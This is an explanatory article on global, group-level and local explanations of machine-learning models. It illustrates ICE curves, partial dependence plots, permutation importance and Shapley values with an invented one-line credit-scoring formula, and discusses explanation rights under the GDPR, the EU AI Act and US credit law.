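# Explaining an AI system at three levels: the whole model, groups of similar cases and single decisions

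## Three levels of explanation and what it means for them to agree

An explanation of an AI system describes, in terms a person can follow, how the system gets from its input to its output. Explanations come at three levels. A global explanation covers how the system behaves across all the cases people use it for, a group explanation covers a defined subset of those cases, and a local explanation covers one output for one case. Although all three describe the same system, they often don't fit together, and part of the difficulty is that "fit together" has at least four meanings.

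### Models, scores and black boxes

A model is a function that takes a description of a case and returns a number or a category. Each input, such as an applicant's income, is called a feature. Developers usually build a model by training it, which means adjusting its internal settings until its outputs fit past data. Credit models typically return a score, which the lender turns into a decision by applying a cut-off. Explaining the score does not necessarily explain the decision, because a feature can change the score a lot without moving it across the cut-off.

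The March 2025 draft of ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), an international specification published that September, distinguishes two reasons people call a model a black box. A model is a closed box if an outsider can obtain only its outputs. It is an opaque box if its decision process isn't available in any form a person could understand, even with full access. A large neural network is opaque even to the bank that owns it, although the bank has full access. If a regulator can only send test cases to a bank's one-line scoring formula, the formula is closed to the regulator but may not be opaque.

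Some models need no separate explanation because a person can read them directly. The usual example is a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, point out that a tree can be readable at one level and not another. A reader can understand a small tree as a whole, but in a large tree can follow only the few questions behind any single prediction. Even simple formulas are harder to interpret than they look. *Scope of Interpretability*, a chapter from an earlier edition of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, gives the example of a formula for house prices in which more rooms lower the price. This makes sense because the formula also includes floor area, so the weight on rooms reflects the difference in price between houses of equal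 size.

For everything else there are post-hoc explanations, which come from analysing the model after training. One common kind is a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate the outputs of the complex one. A post-hoc explanation is separate from the model and can be wrong about it. The distinction is not sharp, though. *Methods Overview*, from a later edition of the same textbook, notes that multiplying each input of a linear formula by its weight and subtracting the average effect gives exactly the same numbers as a well-known post-hoc method.

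### One question for each level

A global explanation describes how a model decides in general. *VINE* (Britton, 2019) uses the example of a model that predicts daily ridership for a bike-sharing scheme, where a global explanation might be that warm weather brings more riders. Britton acknowledges that this is a simplification, since temperature may not matter at all on days of pouring rain.

At the level of single decisions, we explain why one case came out as it did. For one day, the explanation might be that ridership would have been 10% higher without the rain. This kind of explanation doesn't show how the model will treat other cases. If a temperature of 75°F added 60 riders to the prediction for one Tuesday, we can't tell from that alone what 75°F will do on another day.

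Group-level explanations describe which cases the model treats alike, and how. For example, temperature might raise predicted ridership on weekends but matter less on weekdays. Britton calls these explanations regional and thinks of them as exceptions to the global rule. Other researchers speak of cohorts or subgroups. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CohEx*, place all three levels on one scale, where a group explanation is global if a single group contains every case and local if each case has its own group.

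Meng and colleagues' motivating example shows what explaining groups of similar cases can add. An invented model classifies patients by age and by the share of relatives who have a disease, and a feature's importance is measured by how small a change in it would flip the prediction. Age is the more important feature over all patients, but splitting them into three groups is more informative. Both features matter for young patients with many affected relatives, and only age matters for young and middle-aged patients with few affected relatives. Neither matters for older patients, because no small change would alter the prediction.

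One can explain a group either by treating it as the whole dataset and applying a global method, or by explaining each member separately and then listing or combining the results. The two approaches may give different explanations.

### A lender with a one-line model

An invented lender makes the levels concrete. Its model is adapted from a toy example that Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues used in *GRANITE* (2026), a method for finding groups within which different explanations coincide. The score is

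F = 3·X1·X2 + X3

and the lender approves a loan when F is above 0. X1 is the recent growth in the applicant's borrowing, standardised so that it follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. X2 is +1 for a business applicant and −1 for a private one. X3 is +1 for a home owner and −1 for anyone else. The three features are independent of each other, and both values of X2 and of X3 are equally likely.

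The first term is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Growth in borrowing counts in favour of a business (perhaps it is expanding) and against a private person (perhaps they are in trouble). Working out when F exceeds 0 gives the lender's whole policy:

| | Home owner | Not a home owner |
|---|---|---|
| Business applicant | approve if X1 is above −1/3 | approve if X1 is above 1/3 |
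| Private applicant | approve if X1 is below 1/3 | approve if X1 is below −1/3 |

Applicant A is a business applicant and home owner whose borrowing grew by one unit, written (1, 1, 1). A's score is 3 + 1 = 4, and the lender approves the loan. Applicant B, written (1, −1, 1), differs only in being a private applicant. B's score is −3 + 1 = −2, and the lender refuses. Owning a home affects A's score but not the decision, since without the home the score would fall from 4 to 2 and the lender would still approve.

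A global explanation of this model is that owning a home adds 2 points compared with an otherwise identical applicant who owns none, and that one more unit of borrowing growth leaves the score unchanged on average over all applicants. At the group level, that same unit adds 3 points for business applicants and subtracts 3 for private ones. At the local level, B lost 3 points through growing debt as a private borrower and gained 1 from the house. All three explanations are correct, and the formula is fully known. But a manager who read only the global explanation would conclude that borrowing growth is harmless, even though it lowered B's score.

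### Four kinds of agreement

The lender's three explanations agree perfectly in one sense, which we can call agreement in sum, because the contributions in single cases add up, or average out, to the global figure. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach, 2022) formally requires the global importance of a feature to equal the expected value of its local importance. The paper motivates this requirement with its own loan model. It would be baffling to learn that age is crucial to the model overall but plays no part in the prediction for any individual borrower. The requirement rules out that case but still allows the lender's problem, where contributions of +3 for half the applicants and −3 for the other half average to zero, even though no applicant has a contribution of zero.

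Replacing the global figure with one for a group raises a further problem. Many local methods explain a case by comparing it with other cases, including some outside the group. Meng and colleagues point out that two models that behave identically inside a group can then receive different averaged explanations for it, because they behave differently outside it.

A second meaning of agreement is that a reason given for one decision should have no counterexample among the others. Rudin and Shaposhnik (2019), in *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, describe someone who learns that they were refused credit because their credit history was no more than ten years long, while another person with a shorter history got credit. Suppose the lender tells B that the reason was growth in borrowing, but A's borrowing grew by exactly as much. Half of all applicants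 whose borrowing grew get their loan, so growth in borrowing predicts the decision no better than a coin toss. The reason "a private applicant whose borrowing grew by more than a third of a unit" has no counterexample, because everyone who fits that description is refused, whether or not they own a home.

Dasgupta and colleagues split this idea into consistency and sufficiency, which they illustrate with a classifier that names the habitat in a photograph. Consistency means that two pictures with the same explanation, "contains a zebra", also get the same label. Sufficiency means that any picture with a zebra in it gets that label, even if its official explanation mentions a baobab tree instead. Both are matters of degree, and sufficiency is the share of cases meeting a stated reason that receive the same output as the case explained. The share is 50% for B's first reason and 100% for the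 second. The lender can prove the second figure from the formula. With an opaque model, the usual evidence is past cases, which can't rule out an exception in the next applicant. In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), for example, a rule offered as the reason for one high-risk prediction also fitted 700 earlier cases, and the model had rated all of them high-risk.

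Agreement in ranking is what many practitioners seem to have in mind. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) bases its measures on what people who work with explanations said they count as a conflict between two of them. Feature agreement compares which features make the top of each list, rank agreement also compares their order, and sign agreement checks whether each feature pushes the prediction the same way. The measures can compare any two explanations, including those from different levels, and the lender's explanations disagree in ranking. Globally, home ownership is worth 2 points and borrowing growth 0. For both A and B, a unit of borrowing growth is worth 3 points, in opposite directions, and outranks home ownership. If the lender averaged the sizes of the effects and ignored their signs, borrowing growth would rank first globally, with 3 points. But the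 levels would no longer agree in sum, because the global figure would no longer be the average of the signed contributions.

Explanations at different levels may not need to rank features alike. Herbinger and colleagues use the word "disagreement" only for explanations at the same level because, they argue, local and global explanations describe fundamentally different things. If a feature matters a great deal for a few people and little for most, its local and global rankings can differ and both be correct. However, a reader who sees only the two rankings cannot tell this from an error.

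These three kinds of agreement compare explanations with each other or with other cases. The fourth, usually called fidelity or faithfulness, compares each explanation with the model. It too has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, which ISO/IEC's draft calls behavioural accuracy, someone who follows the explanation arrives at the model's outputs. The strong form concerns how the model produced the output. Here the draft distinguishes a justification, which is information sufficient to choose the decision, from a rationale, which identifies what actually affected it.

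An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. Rudin and Shaposhnik imagine a summary saying that the model predicted default for all 500 people with under five years of credit history. They note that this would hold even if the model never used credit history, so a summary with no counterexamples may still not give the model's reasons. Similarly, contributions can add up exactly and still credit features that the model did not use for that case. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) proves this for Shapley values, which average a feature's added contribution over all orders in which the features could be revealed.

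Amoukou and Brunel's proof assumes exact computation and independent features, so poor estimation can't explain the result. In their simplest example, a model applies a formula that uses only features one and two when feature six is at or below zero, and otherwise one that uses only features three and four. A case under the first formula still receives contributions for features three and four, because the Shapley value averages over stages at which feature six is not yet known. They regard this as a clear failure of a local explanation. A defender could answer that a Shapley value compares a case with a population, part of which falls under the other formula, so features three and four belong in the comparison. That justifies the value, but it doesn't help an applicant who reads the values as a list of the features the model used in their case.

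### The same outcome and the same reasons

Group explanations are also ambiguous, since cases can be alike in their outcome or in the rule that applies to them. The lender's approved applicants all had the same outcome, but for different reasons, because some are businesses that borrowed more and others are private people who borrowed less. The same rule applies to all the business applicants, but only half of them get a loan.

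Much of the work on this distinction comes from fairness research, where groups are typically defined by sex, race or age. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) describes two loan applicants who differ only in one such characteristic. Both get the loan, but the model counts debt more heavily against one and income more heavily in favor of the other. The survey calls this procedural bias, and a check of outcomes alone would not detect it. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) extends the point to error rates, which can be nearly equal across groups even when the model reaches its decisions differently in each.

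Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) show in *Beyond Demographic Parity* how the two kinds of sameness relate. They compute Shapley values for every member of two groups and test whether the groups' contributions follow the same distribution. If they do, the predictions must also follow the same distribution, because each person's contributions sum to that person's prediction, up to a constant. The converse fails. In their counterexample, a model adds two features. In one group the first feature lies between −3 and −1 and the second varies around +2, and in the other group the features swap roles. The totals have the same distribution in both groups, but the feature that lowers the total in one group raises it in the other.

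The invented lender shows how much this test depends on the attributions it uses. Business and private applicants have the same approval rate, 50%, and the same distribution of scores. A private home owner whose borrowing shrank by one unit scores 3 + 1 = 4, the same as A, but for what a loan officer would call the opposite reason. Shapley values split the 3 points of the interaction evenly between its two features, so both applicants get 1.5 for borrowing growth, 1.5 for applicant type and 1 for the house. The attributions also match across the two groups as a whole. The lender therefore passes the test for equal reasons, although more borrowing raises every business applicant's score and lowers every private applicant's.

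## Who needs which level, and what the law requires

An explanation that helps one reader can be useless to another, so anyone explaining an AI system should first decide who the explanation is for and what those readers must be able to do with it. Users of *LEx* (2021), a framework for choosing among kinds of explanation, list the people who need an explanation and what each needs it for before they choose a form. To keep the choice fair, they imagine that they know nothing of their own circumstances, an idea taken from the philosopher John Rawls. Asghari, Birner and colleagues (2022) start from similar questions about automated decisions and also ask what can be explained about the system in use. For example, a loan applicant may need the exact reason for a refusal when the lender's model is opaque and the lender can offer only an approximation.

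### Five readers of one model

For the invented lender, whose score is F = 3·X1·X2 + X3, the readers and their needs might look like this:

| Reader | What they must be able to do | Levels they need most |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | find where the model goes wrong and repair it | global and group, with single cases as examples of faults |
| Auditor | test whether the model behaves as the lender claims, and for whom it behaves differently | global and group, with single cases as checks |
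| Regulator | decide whether the lender may use the model in this way | global and group, plus the lender's reasons for its design |
| Caseworker | decide whether to follow the score for the applicant at hand | local, plus the group explanation for applicants of that kind |
| Affected person | correct the data, contest the decision or get a different one next time | local, with enough of the general rule to challenge it |

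Developers can't work from the global level alone. A developer who read only that borrowing growth leaves the lender's score unchanged on average might delete the feature. That would leave only X3 in the formula, and the lender would approve every home owner and refuse everyone else. The group explanation would prevent this mistake by giving the effect for businesses and private applicants separately. Specialists in other fields can use the group level too. In *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (2020), which presents a method for explaining at several levels, experts looked at intermediate explanations for one type of pump. They pointed out that the pumps came from different manufacturers and behaved noticeably differently.

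Caseworkers and applicants mostly need local explanations. The ICO's *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, prioritises them because the main aim is to make a result clear to the person it affects. But the ICO considers global explanations just as important, since staff often need them to get a local explanation right. It also wants organisations to tell caseworkers and applicants that tools for explaining black boxes explain them only partly. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since changed UK data protection law, so the guidance is better evidence of good practice than of current duties.

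In the lender example, a correct local explanation can lead to bad advice. Applicant B, the private home owner whose borrowing grew by one unit, would have got the loan if it had grown by less than a third of a unit. If a caseworker therefore advised all refused applicants to borrow less, the advice would help private applicants but harm businesses, whose scores fall when their borrowing falls.

Some people with an auditor's needs work for the lender itself. O'Shaughnessy (2023) describes SR 11-7, a US Federal Reserve document on managing model risk, as nonbinding guidance in which explanation is meant to help people inside a company challenge an algorithm's design.

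### Justifying the system instead of explaining the model

A regulator cannot learn from any of these explanations whether the lender's formula is reasonable. Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, think this question matters more than how the model works. In their account, an institution is accountable when it must justify its conduct to someone who can penalise it if the justification is inadequate, and an explanation is valuable only if it helps with this accountability. They imagine a driver, paralysed in a crash, who asks why it happened and receives a report on the forces acting on the wheel hub and the molecules of the car's body. The report may be true, but the driver wants to know why the wheel came off a month after Ford serviced the car.

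Gillis and Simons sort justifications by what the institution justifies and to whom. They argue that debate about the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has concentrated on explaining a model to an individual. They would rather have the institution justify its design choices to a regulator with the power and resources to act. Those choices include what the model predicts, which data it learned from, which features it uses and how staff combine its output with their own judgement. The invented lender could publish its whole formula without justifying any of these choices. Nobody could learn from F why growing debt counts against private applicants, or whether the lender considered leaving out applicant type.

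Gillis and Simons base their case partly on evidence that people struggle with even simple consumer disclosures. A right to explanation requires them to understand a more technical account, recognise a breach of their rights and act on it. Gillis and Simons also point out that bias and discrimination become visible only when someone analyses many decisions together, which a person who knows the reasons for one refusal can't do. This is a good argument for giving regulators global and group explanations, but a weaker one against explaining decisions to individuals. An applicant might notice that the lender recorded their debts wrongly, which a regulator reviewing the whole system is unlikely to catch.

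### Layers from an impact assessment

Article 35 of the GDPR requires organisations to carry out a data protection impact assessment before high-risk uses of personal data. As Pasqualone explains, they must assess and mitigate the risks to people's rights and freedoms. Malgieri and Kaminski (2020), in *Multi layered Explanations from Algorithmic Impact Assessments in the GDPR*, propose using this assessment to connect oversight of the whole system with the rights of individuals. The organisation would use what it learns about its algorithm to give explanations in several layers: general information about the algorithm, group-based explanations, and the legal justification of individual decisions. They describe this as a circular process rather than a one-off statement.

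These layers resemble the three levels of explanation, but the last layer requires more than a local explanation contains. The points that B lost and gained explain the score. To justify the refusal legally, the lender would also have to show that it may count growing debt against private applicants in this way, which no attribution method can establish.

Kaminski and Malgieri (2021) argue in a later version, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Under the GDPR*, that multi-layered explanations describe the GDPR's aim more accurately than a right to explanation does, and that they fill gaps between its individual rights and its oversight of systems. They acknowledge that impact assessments have shortcomings and call for a template assessment designed for algorithms. The idea has had some influence on technical work, since *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* cites the GDPR as one reason to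 explain at several levels. But the layers are an interpretation of the GDPR, and none of its articles lists them.

### What the GDPR gives the person affected

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) recounts that scholars long disagreed about whether these provisions amount to a right to an explanation.

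In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that Article 15(1)(h) gives such a right. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received, including her score, showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the actual decision.

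The CJEU held that CK could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a form that lets her understand which of her data the agency used. An expert for the Austrian court had wanted the agency to hand over its formula, CK's value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check the calculation. But the CJEU held that neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that a national court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

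For B, such a statement could be that borrowing growth below a third of a unit would have led to approval. This is short, local and correct, but it leaves out that the same growth would have helped a business applicant. The Court said the right covers both how the mechanism works and the result. The judgment doesn't settle how much of the general mechanism must accompany such a statement.

A company also cannot refuse simply by calling the information a trade secret. It must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides what the person may see.

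CK's case partly supports Gillis and Simons and partly supports their opponents. Her request revealed a contradiction between the explanation and the decision, but she needed a data protection authority, an expert and several courts to pursue it. The parties were still disputing enforcement more than five years after an Austrian court found that the agency had infringed Article 15(1)(h).

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR also require organisations to provide information about automated decisions before anyone asks for it. Mike reports that Sweden's data protection authority fined Klarna Bank in March 2022 over a privacy notice that listed the types of data behind its credit decisions. The authority wanted the notice to include the circumstances that always lead to a refusal. The invented lender would need four such statements, one for each combination of applicant type and home ownership. One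 would be that it always refuses private home owners whose borrowing has grown by a third of a unit or more.

### The AI Act and the 2026 delay

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a further right to an explanation. *Déjà vu?*, a legal comparison of the AI Act and the GDPR, summarises this as a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes using the system's output. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right, so it may mainly be used when a human takes a real part in the decision.

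The timetable became less clear in July 2026, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring. The Act's general starting date remained 2 August 2026, and *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), an analysis by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, advises companies to check the date of each obligation instead of assuming a general delay.

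Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections, which suggests that it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed. A lender could therefore argue that it has no system the article can apply to until December 2027. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists. Until a court or the legislature settles this, a lender would be safer preparing now to give the explanation.

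### Refusing credit in the United States

US law is narrower. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant a "statement of specific reasons for the action taken". Gillis and Simons (2019) read this as a duty to explain only the individual outcome, whereas they think the GDPR probably extends to the logic of the whole model. O'Shaughnessy (2023) likewise describes the US rule as a requirement to give consumers explanations. Both descriptions may be out of date, so a lender should check the current regulation and any official guidance before designing a notice.

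On this reading, the duty doesn't clearly require a reason to hold for other applicants, so "growth in borrowing" might count as a specific reason for refusing B even though it has many counterexamples.

### Groups and agreement in the legal texts

None of these provisions expressly requires a group explanation. The Swedish decision comes closest, because a statement that certain circumstances always lead to refusal describes how the lender treats a defined set of applicants. Article 35 may require group-level analysis in practice, since a lender can hardly assess the risk of discrimination without comparing groups. However, the lender does not have to share that analysis with applicants unless it follows a proposal like Malgieri and Kaminski's.

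The texts also don't require global, group and local explanations to agree with each other. The CJEU's judgment does support fidelity, because the explanation must describe what the company actually applied. The Court added that Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain any difference between the result it gave CK and the result of the actual profiling. A lender whose public notice conflicts with its letter to B might face a similar demand, but that would extend the judgment, which concerned two results for one person, to explanations at different levels. Two faithful explanations can still rank features differently without breaching any of these rules.

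### Choices to record before computing anything

Most of this can go wrong before anyone runs an explanation method if the people involved haven't agreed on what they are explaining. The lender should record the intended reader and purpose, along with three choices.

**Score or final decision.** The record should state whether the explanation covers the score or the final decision, since B's house affected only the score. Even an agency that only sells scores may be making automated decisions in the legal sense. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a law firm's commentary, the CJEU held in a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

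**Model alone or model plus human.** If caseworkers can override the score, an explanation of F doesn't fully explain who gets a loan, and applicants whom F always refuses may sometimes get one. The record should state who can override the score, on what grounds and how often they do. Human involvement also affects whether Article 22 applies. Mike concludes from European cases that human review doesn't take a decision outside the article when the reviewer rubber-stamps the output, with no criteria for interpreting it or no authority to depart from it.

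Changing the reference population, the set of cases used for comparison, can change the contributions for the same applicant. B could reasonably ask for a comparison with private applicants who got the loan, while a developer checking the whole model would probably use all applicants. The lender should record which set it used for each explanation and why, and tell the reader who is in that set.

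## Explaining the whole model and one decision with the same tools

Once the lender has recorded those choices, it can start computing explanations. Most of the common methods need no access to a model's internals. An analyst changes the inputs and summarises how the output changes. Several methods can explain both single decisions and the whole model, because they produce a result for each case, and averaging those results gives a global explanation. In the lender's example, most of the problems come from this averaging.

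| Method | Level | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| ICE curve | local | How would this applicant's score change if one feature changed? |
| Partial dependence plot | global | How would the average score change if everyone had the same value of that feature? |
| Permutation importance | global | How much worse do the predictions get if one feature is scrambled? |
| Shapley values | local, or global once averaged | How far did each feature move this score away from the average? |
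| Counterfactual | local | What is the smallest change that would reverse this decision? |
| LIME | local | Which simple formula imitates the model near this case? |
| Surrogate tree | global | Which short chain of questions imitates the model everywhere? |

### Curves for one feature

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how a model's score for one applicant changes as the analyst varies one feature across its range and holds the others fixed. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) proposed drawing such a curve for every case in the data, extending the partial dependence plot (PDP) that Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001. For each value of a feature, the PDP shows what the average score would be if every applicant had that value and kept their other features. This whole-model curve is therefore exactly the average of the individual ICE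 curves.

For the lender, whose score is F = 3·X1·X2 + X3, the ICE curves for borrowing growth are straight lines. The curve for applicant A, the business with a home owner behind it, is 3·x1 + 1, which rises and crosses the approval cut-off at x1 = −1/3. The curve for applicant B, the private home owner, is −3·x1 + 1, which falls and crosses the cut-off at x1 = 1/3. The other business applicants' lines all rise at the same rate as A's, and the other private applicants' lines all fall at the same rate as B's. Since half of the applicants are of each type and home ownership averages out, the PDP for borrowing growth is flat at 0.

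The PDP for applicant type is also flat at 0, because borrowing growth averages zero. Only the PDP for home ownership varies, from −1 for applicants who don't own a home to +1 for those who do. Someone who saw just the three PDPs would conclude that the lender considers only home ownership.

The same thing happens with models learned from data. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which each unit of one feature lowered the outcome by 5 if a second feature was negative and raised it by 5 otherwise. They trained a model on these cases, and its PDP for the first feature suggested no meaningful relationship, but the ICE curves split into a rising group and a falling one. In a model of Boston house prices, the PDP for the average age of an area's homes was also mostly flat. When the researchers shifted the ICE curves to start from the same point, some rose and others fell, and the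 gap between them reached about 14% of the range of prices. Colouring the curves showed that greater age went with higher predictions mainly where homes had more rooms.

If a feature takes part in no interaction, its ICE curves all have the same shape and differ only in height. The PDP then describes the feature's effect on everyone, and nothing more complicated is needed. Drawing the ICE curves first shows whether this is so. They also suit a caseworker, who can read off the score an applicant would have at any level of borrowing.

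Both plots rely on invented cases, which can be unrealistic if features are correlated. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega, 2021), a survey for practitioners, warns that a PDP then averages over unlikely cases. As an alternative, it describes accumulated local effects (ALE) plots, which add up differences in prediction between nearby values of the feature instead of averaging predictions.

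### Permutation importance

A PDP shows the direction of a feature's effect but not how much the model's accuracy depends on that feature. An analyst can measure this with permutation importance, by calculating the model's average error on cases with known outcomes, shuffling one feature's values among the applicants, and calculating the error again. The shuffled column contains the same values, but they no longer carry any information about the applicant in each row.

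Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a model's reliance on a feature as its error after the feature is scrambled divided by its original error. A ratio of 1 means scrambling leaves the error unchanged, and a ratio of 2 means it doubles the error. One can also subtract the original error instead of dividing by it. Because the result of a single shuffle depends partly on chance, Fisher and colleagues average over every pairing of one person's value with another person's remaining features. If the dataset is too large for this, they split it in half and swap values between the halves.

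Suppose the lender's score differs from each applicant's true creditworthiness by a random error whose square averages 2. Shuffling borrowing growth replaces X1 with an unrelated value. The squared difference between two such values averages 2, and the formula multiplies the difference by 3, so the shuffle adds 9 × 2 = 18 to the average squared error. Shuffling applicant type also adds 18, and shuffling home ownership adds 2. The ratios of shuffled to original error are therefore 10, 10 and 2. Unlike in the PDP, borrowing growth now looks far more important than home ownership.

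These ratios depend on how predictable the outcome is. If the original squared error were 18 instead of 2, the same formula would have ratios of 2, 2 and about 1.1, although the differences would still be 18, 18 and 2. Borrowing growth and applicant type tie when the lender explains scores, but not when it explains decisions. Shuffling borrowing growth would change the lender's decision for about 47% of applicants, shuffling applicant type for 37% and shuffling home ownership for 13%. One reason shuffling applicant type changes fewer decisions than shuffling borrowing growth is that half of all applicants keep the same type after the shuffle.

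Permutation importance suits a developer who wants to know which inputs need careful measurement, or an auditor checking whether accuracy depends on a sensitive feature. It doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers a prediction, so the lender's figure of 18 would be the same if growing debt hurt businesses and helped private applicants. It also describes only one model. Fisher and colleagues stress that other models may predict equally well while relying on different features, and they propose reporting the highest and lowest reliance among all models that perform nearly as well as a chosen one. Retraining the model without a feature compares two models and doesn't measure how much either relies on the feature.

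### Shapley values for one applicant

A Shapley value divides the gap between one applicant's score and the average score among the features. The analyst starts with nothing known about the applicant, reveals the features one at a time and records how much each changes the expected score. Because the result depends on the order, the Shapley value averages over all orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

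Here φᵢ is the value for feature i, n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that doesn't contain i. The term v(S) is the average score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others vary as they do in the reference population. The factorial fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before feature i.

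The lender has three features and therefore six orders. Its average score is 0. For applicant A, with values (1, 1, 1), learning only the borrowing growth leaves the expected score at 0, because A could still be of either type. Learning only the type leaves it at 0 as well. Whichever of the two comes second adds the full 3 points:

| Order of revealing | X1 adds | X2 adds | X3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
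| X1, X2, X3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| X1, X3, X2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| X2, X1, X3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| X2, X3, X1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| X3, X1, X2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| X3, X2, X1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

A's Shapley values are (1.5, 1.5, 1), which sum to the score of 4. For B the interaction is worth −3 instead of 3, so the values are (−1.5, −1.5, 1) and sum to −2. B's ICE curve shows that the score would rise by 3 if borrowing growth fell from 1 to 0. Growth's Shapley value is −1.5 because the method assigns half of that change to B's status as a private applicant. An applicant who reads that borrowing growth lowered their score by 1.5 points might therefore expect to gain only 1.5 points by undoing it.

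In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) built SHAP on this formula, which comes from game theory. They considered all methods that explain an output as a base value plus one number per feature, and proved that only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. The base value and the numbers add up to the model's output, a feature missing from the case gets zero, and a feature's number never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. This result is the main argument for choosing Shapley values, particularly for someone who needs a complete account of one score in the model's own units.

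The proof doesn't specify how to handle the features that are not yet known. One can draw their values from the whole reference population or only from cases that resemble the applicant in the known features. The two methods give the same result for the lender because its features are independent, but they can differ when features are correlated.

The other difficulty is computation, since twenty features already form over a million sets. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP evaluates the model on a sample of sets and estimates all the values together with a weighted regression. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) found a way to compute the values exactly in a reasonable time for models built from decision trees. They estimated that general-purpose methods would have needed almost two days of processor time for the explanations in their kidney-disease experiments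 alone.

### From single applicants to the whole model

Averaging Shapley values over all applicants can hide a feature's effect. An applicant's value for borrowing growth is 1.5·x1·x2, which is positive as often as negative, so its average is 0. The average for home ownership is also 0, even though home ownership moves every applicant's score by exactly one point. Shapley values measure distance from the average, so when features are independent and the analyst averages over the reference population, the signed mean of every feature is 0 for any model. The signed means agree in sum with the local values but contain no information about the model.

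Practitioners therefore usually drop the signs and average the sizes. For the lender this gives about 1.20 for borrowing growth, 1.20 for applicant type and 1.00 for home ownership. Borrowing growth no longer looks irrelevant, but readers can't tell from the average that growth helps businesses and hurts private applicants, or how the effect varies in size. For about half of all applicants, those whose borrowing changed by less than two-thirds of a unit in either direction, home ownership has a larger Shapley value than borrowing growth. The global ranking is correct for the averages but wrong for these applicants.

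The size of the gap between features also depends on the method. Permutation importance is nine times as high for borrowing growth as for home ownership (18 against 2), but the mean absolute Shapley values differ by a factor of only 1.2. Both calculations are correct. The permutation figures are squared, and taking square roots reduces the factor from 9 to 3. Shapley values split the interaction between two features, which halves the factor to 1.5. Averaging absolute values gives large contributions less weight than averaging squares does, which reduces the factor to 1.2.

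Herbinger and colleagues classify methods by how they handle interactions. A "pure" effect leaves out a feature's interactions, as the PDP does here. A "partial" effect includes a share of them, as the Shapley value does, and a "full" effect includes them entirely. In the lender's formula, these effects of borrowing growth on A's score are 0, 1.5 and 3.

Showing every Shapley value instead of one average per feature avoids some of these problems. Lundberg and colleagues studied a mortality risk model that used 79 features of 14,407 people. They set a bar chart of mean absolute Shapley values beside a plot with one dot per person, positioned by how far a feature raised or lowered that person's predicted risk. Many medical tests had short bars but a long tail of dots to the right, because abnormal results were rare but sharply raised the predicted risk of the people who had them. A developer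 who deleted the features with short bars could therefore remove the ones that mattered most to those patients' predictions.

A second kind of plot puts the feature's own value on the horizontal axis. For the lender, it would show two crossing lines, one for each type of applicant. Lundberg and colleagues found a similar but less extreme pattern for blood pressure. A reading of 180, which many people in the data had, raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones. Their SHAP interaction values separate the effects of feature combinations from the effects of single features. For applicant A, the values would be 0 points for borrowing growth alone, 0 for applicant type alone, 1 for home ownership and 3 for the combination of growth and type. This describes the formula exactly but makes the explanation longer, since a model with 20 features has 190 pairs.

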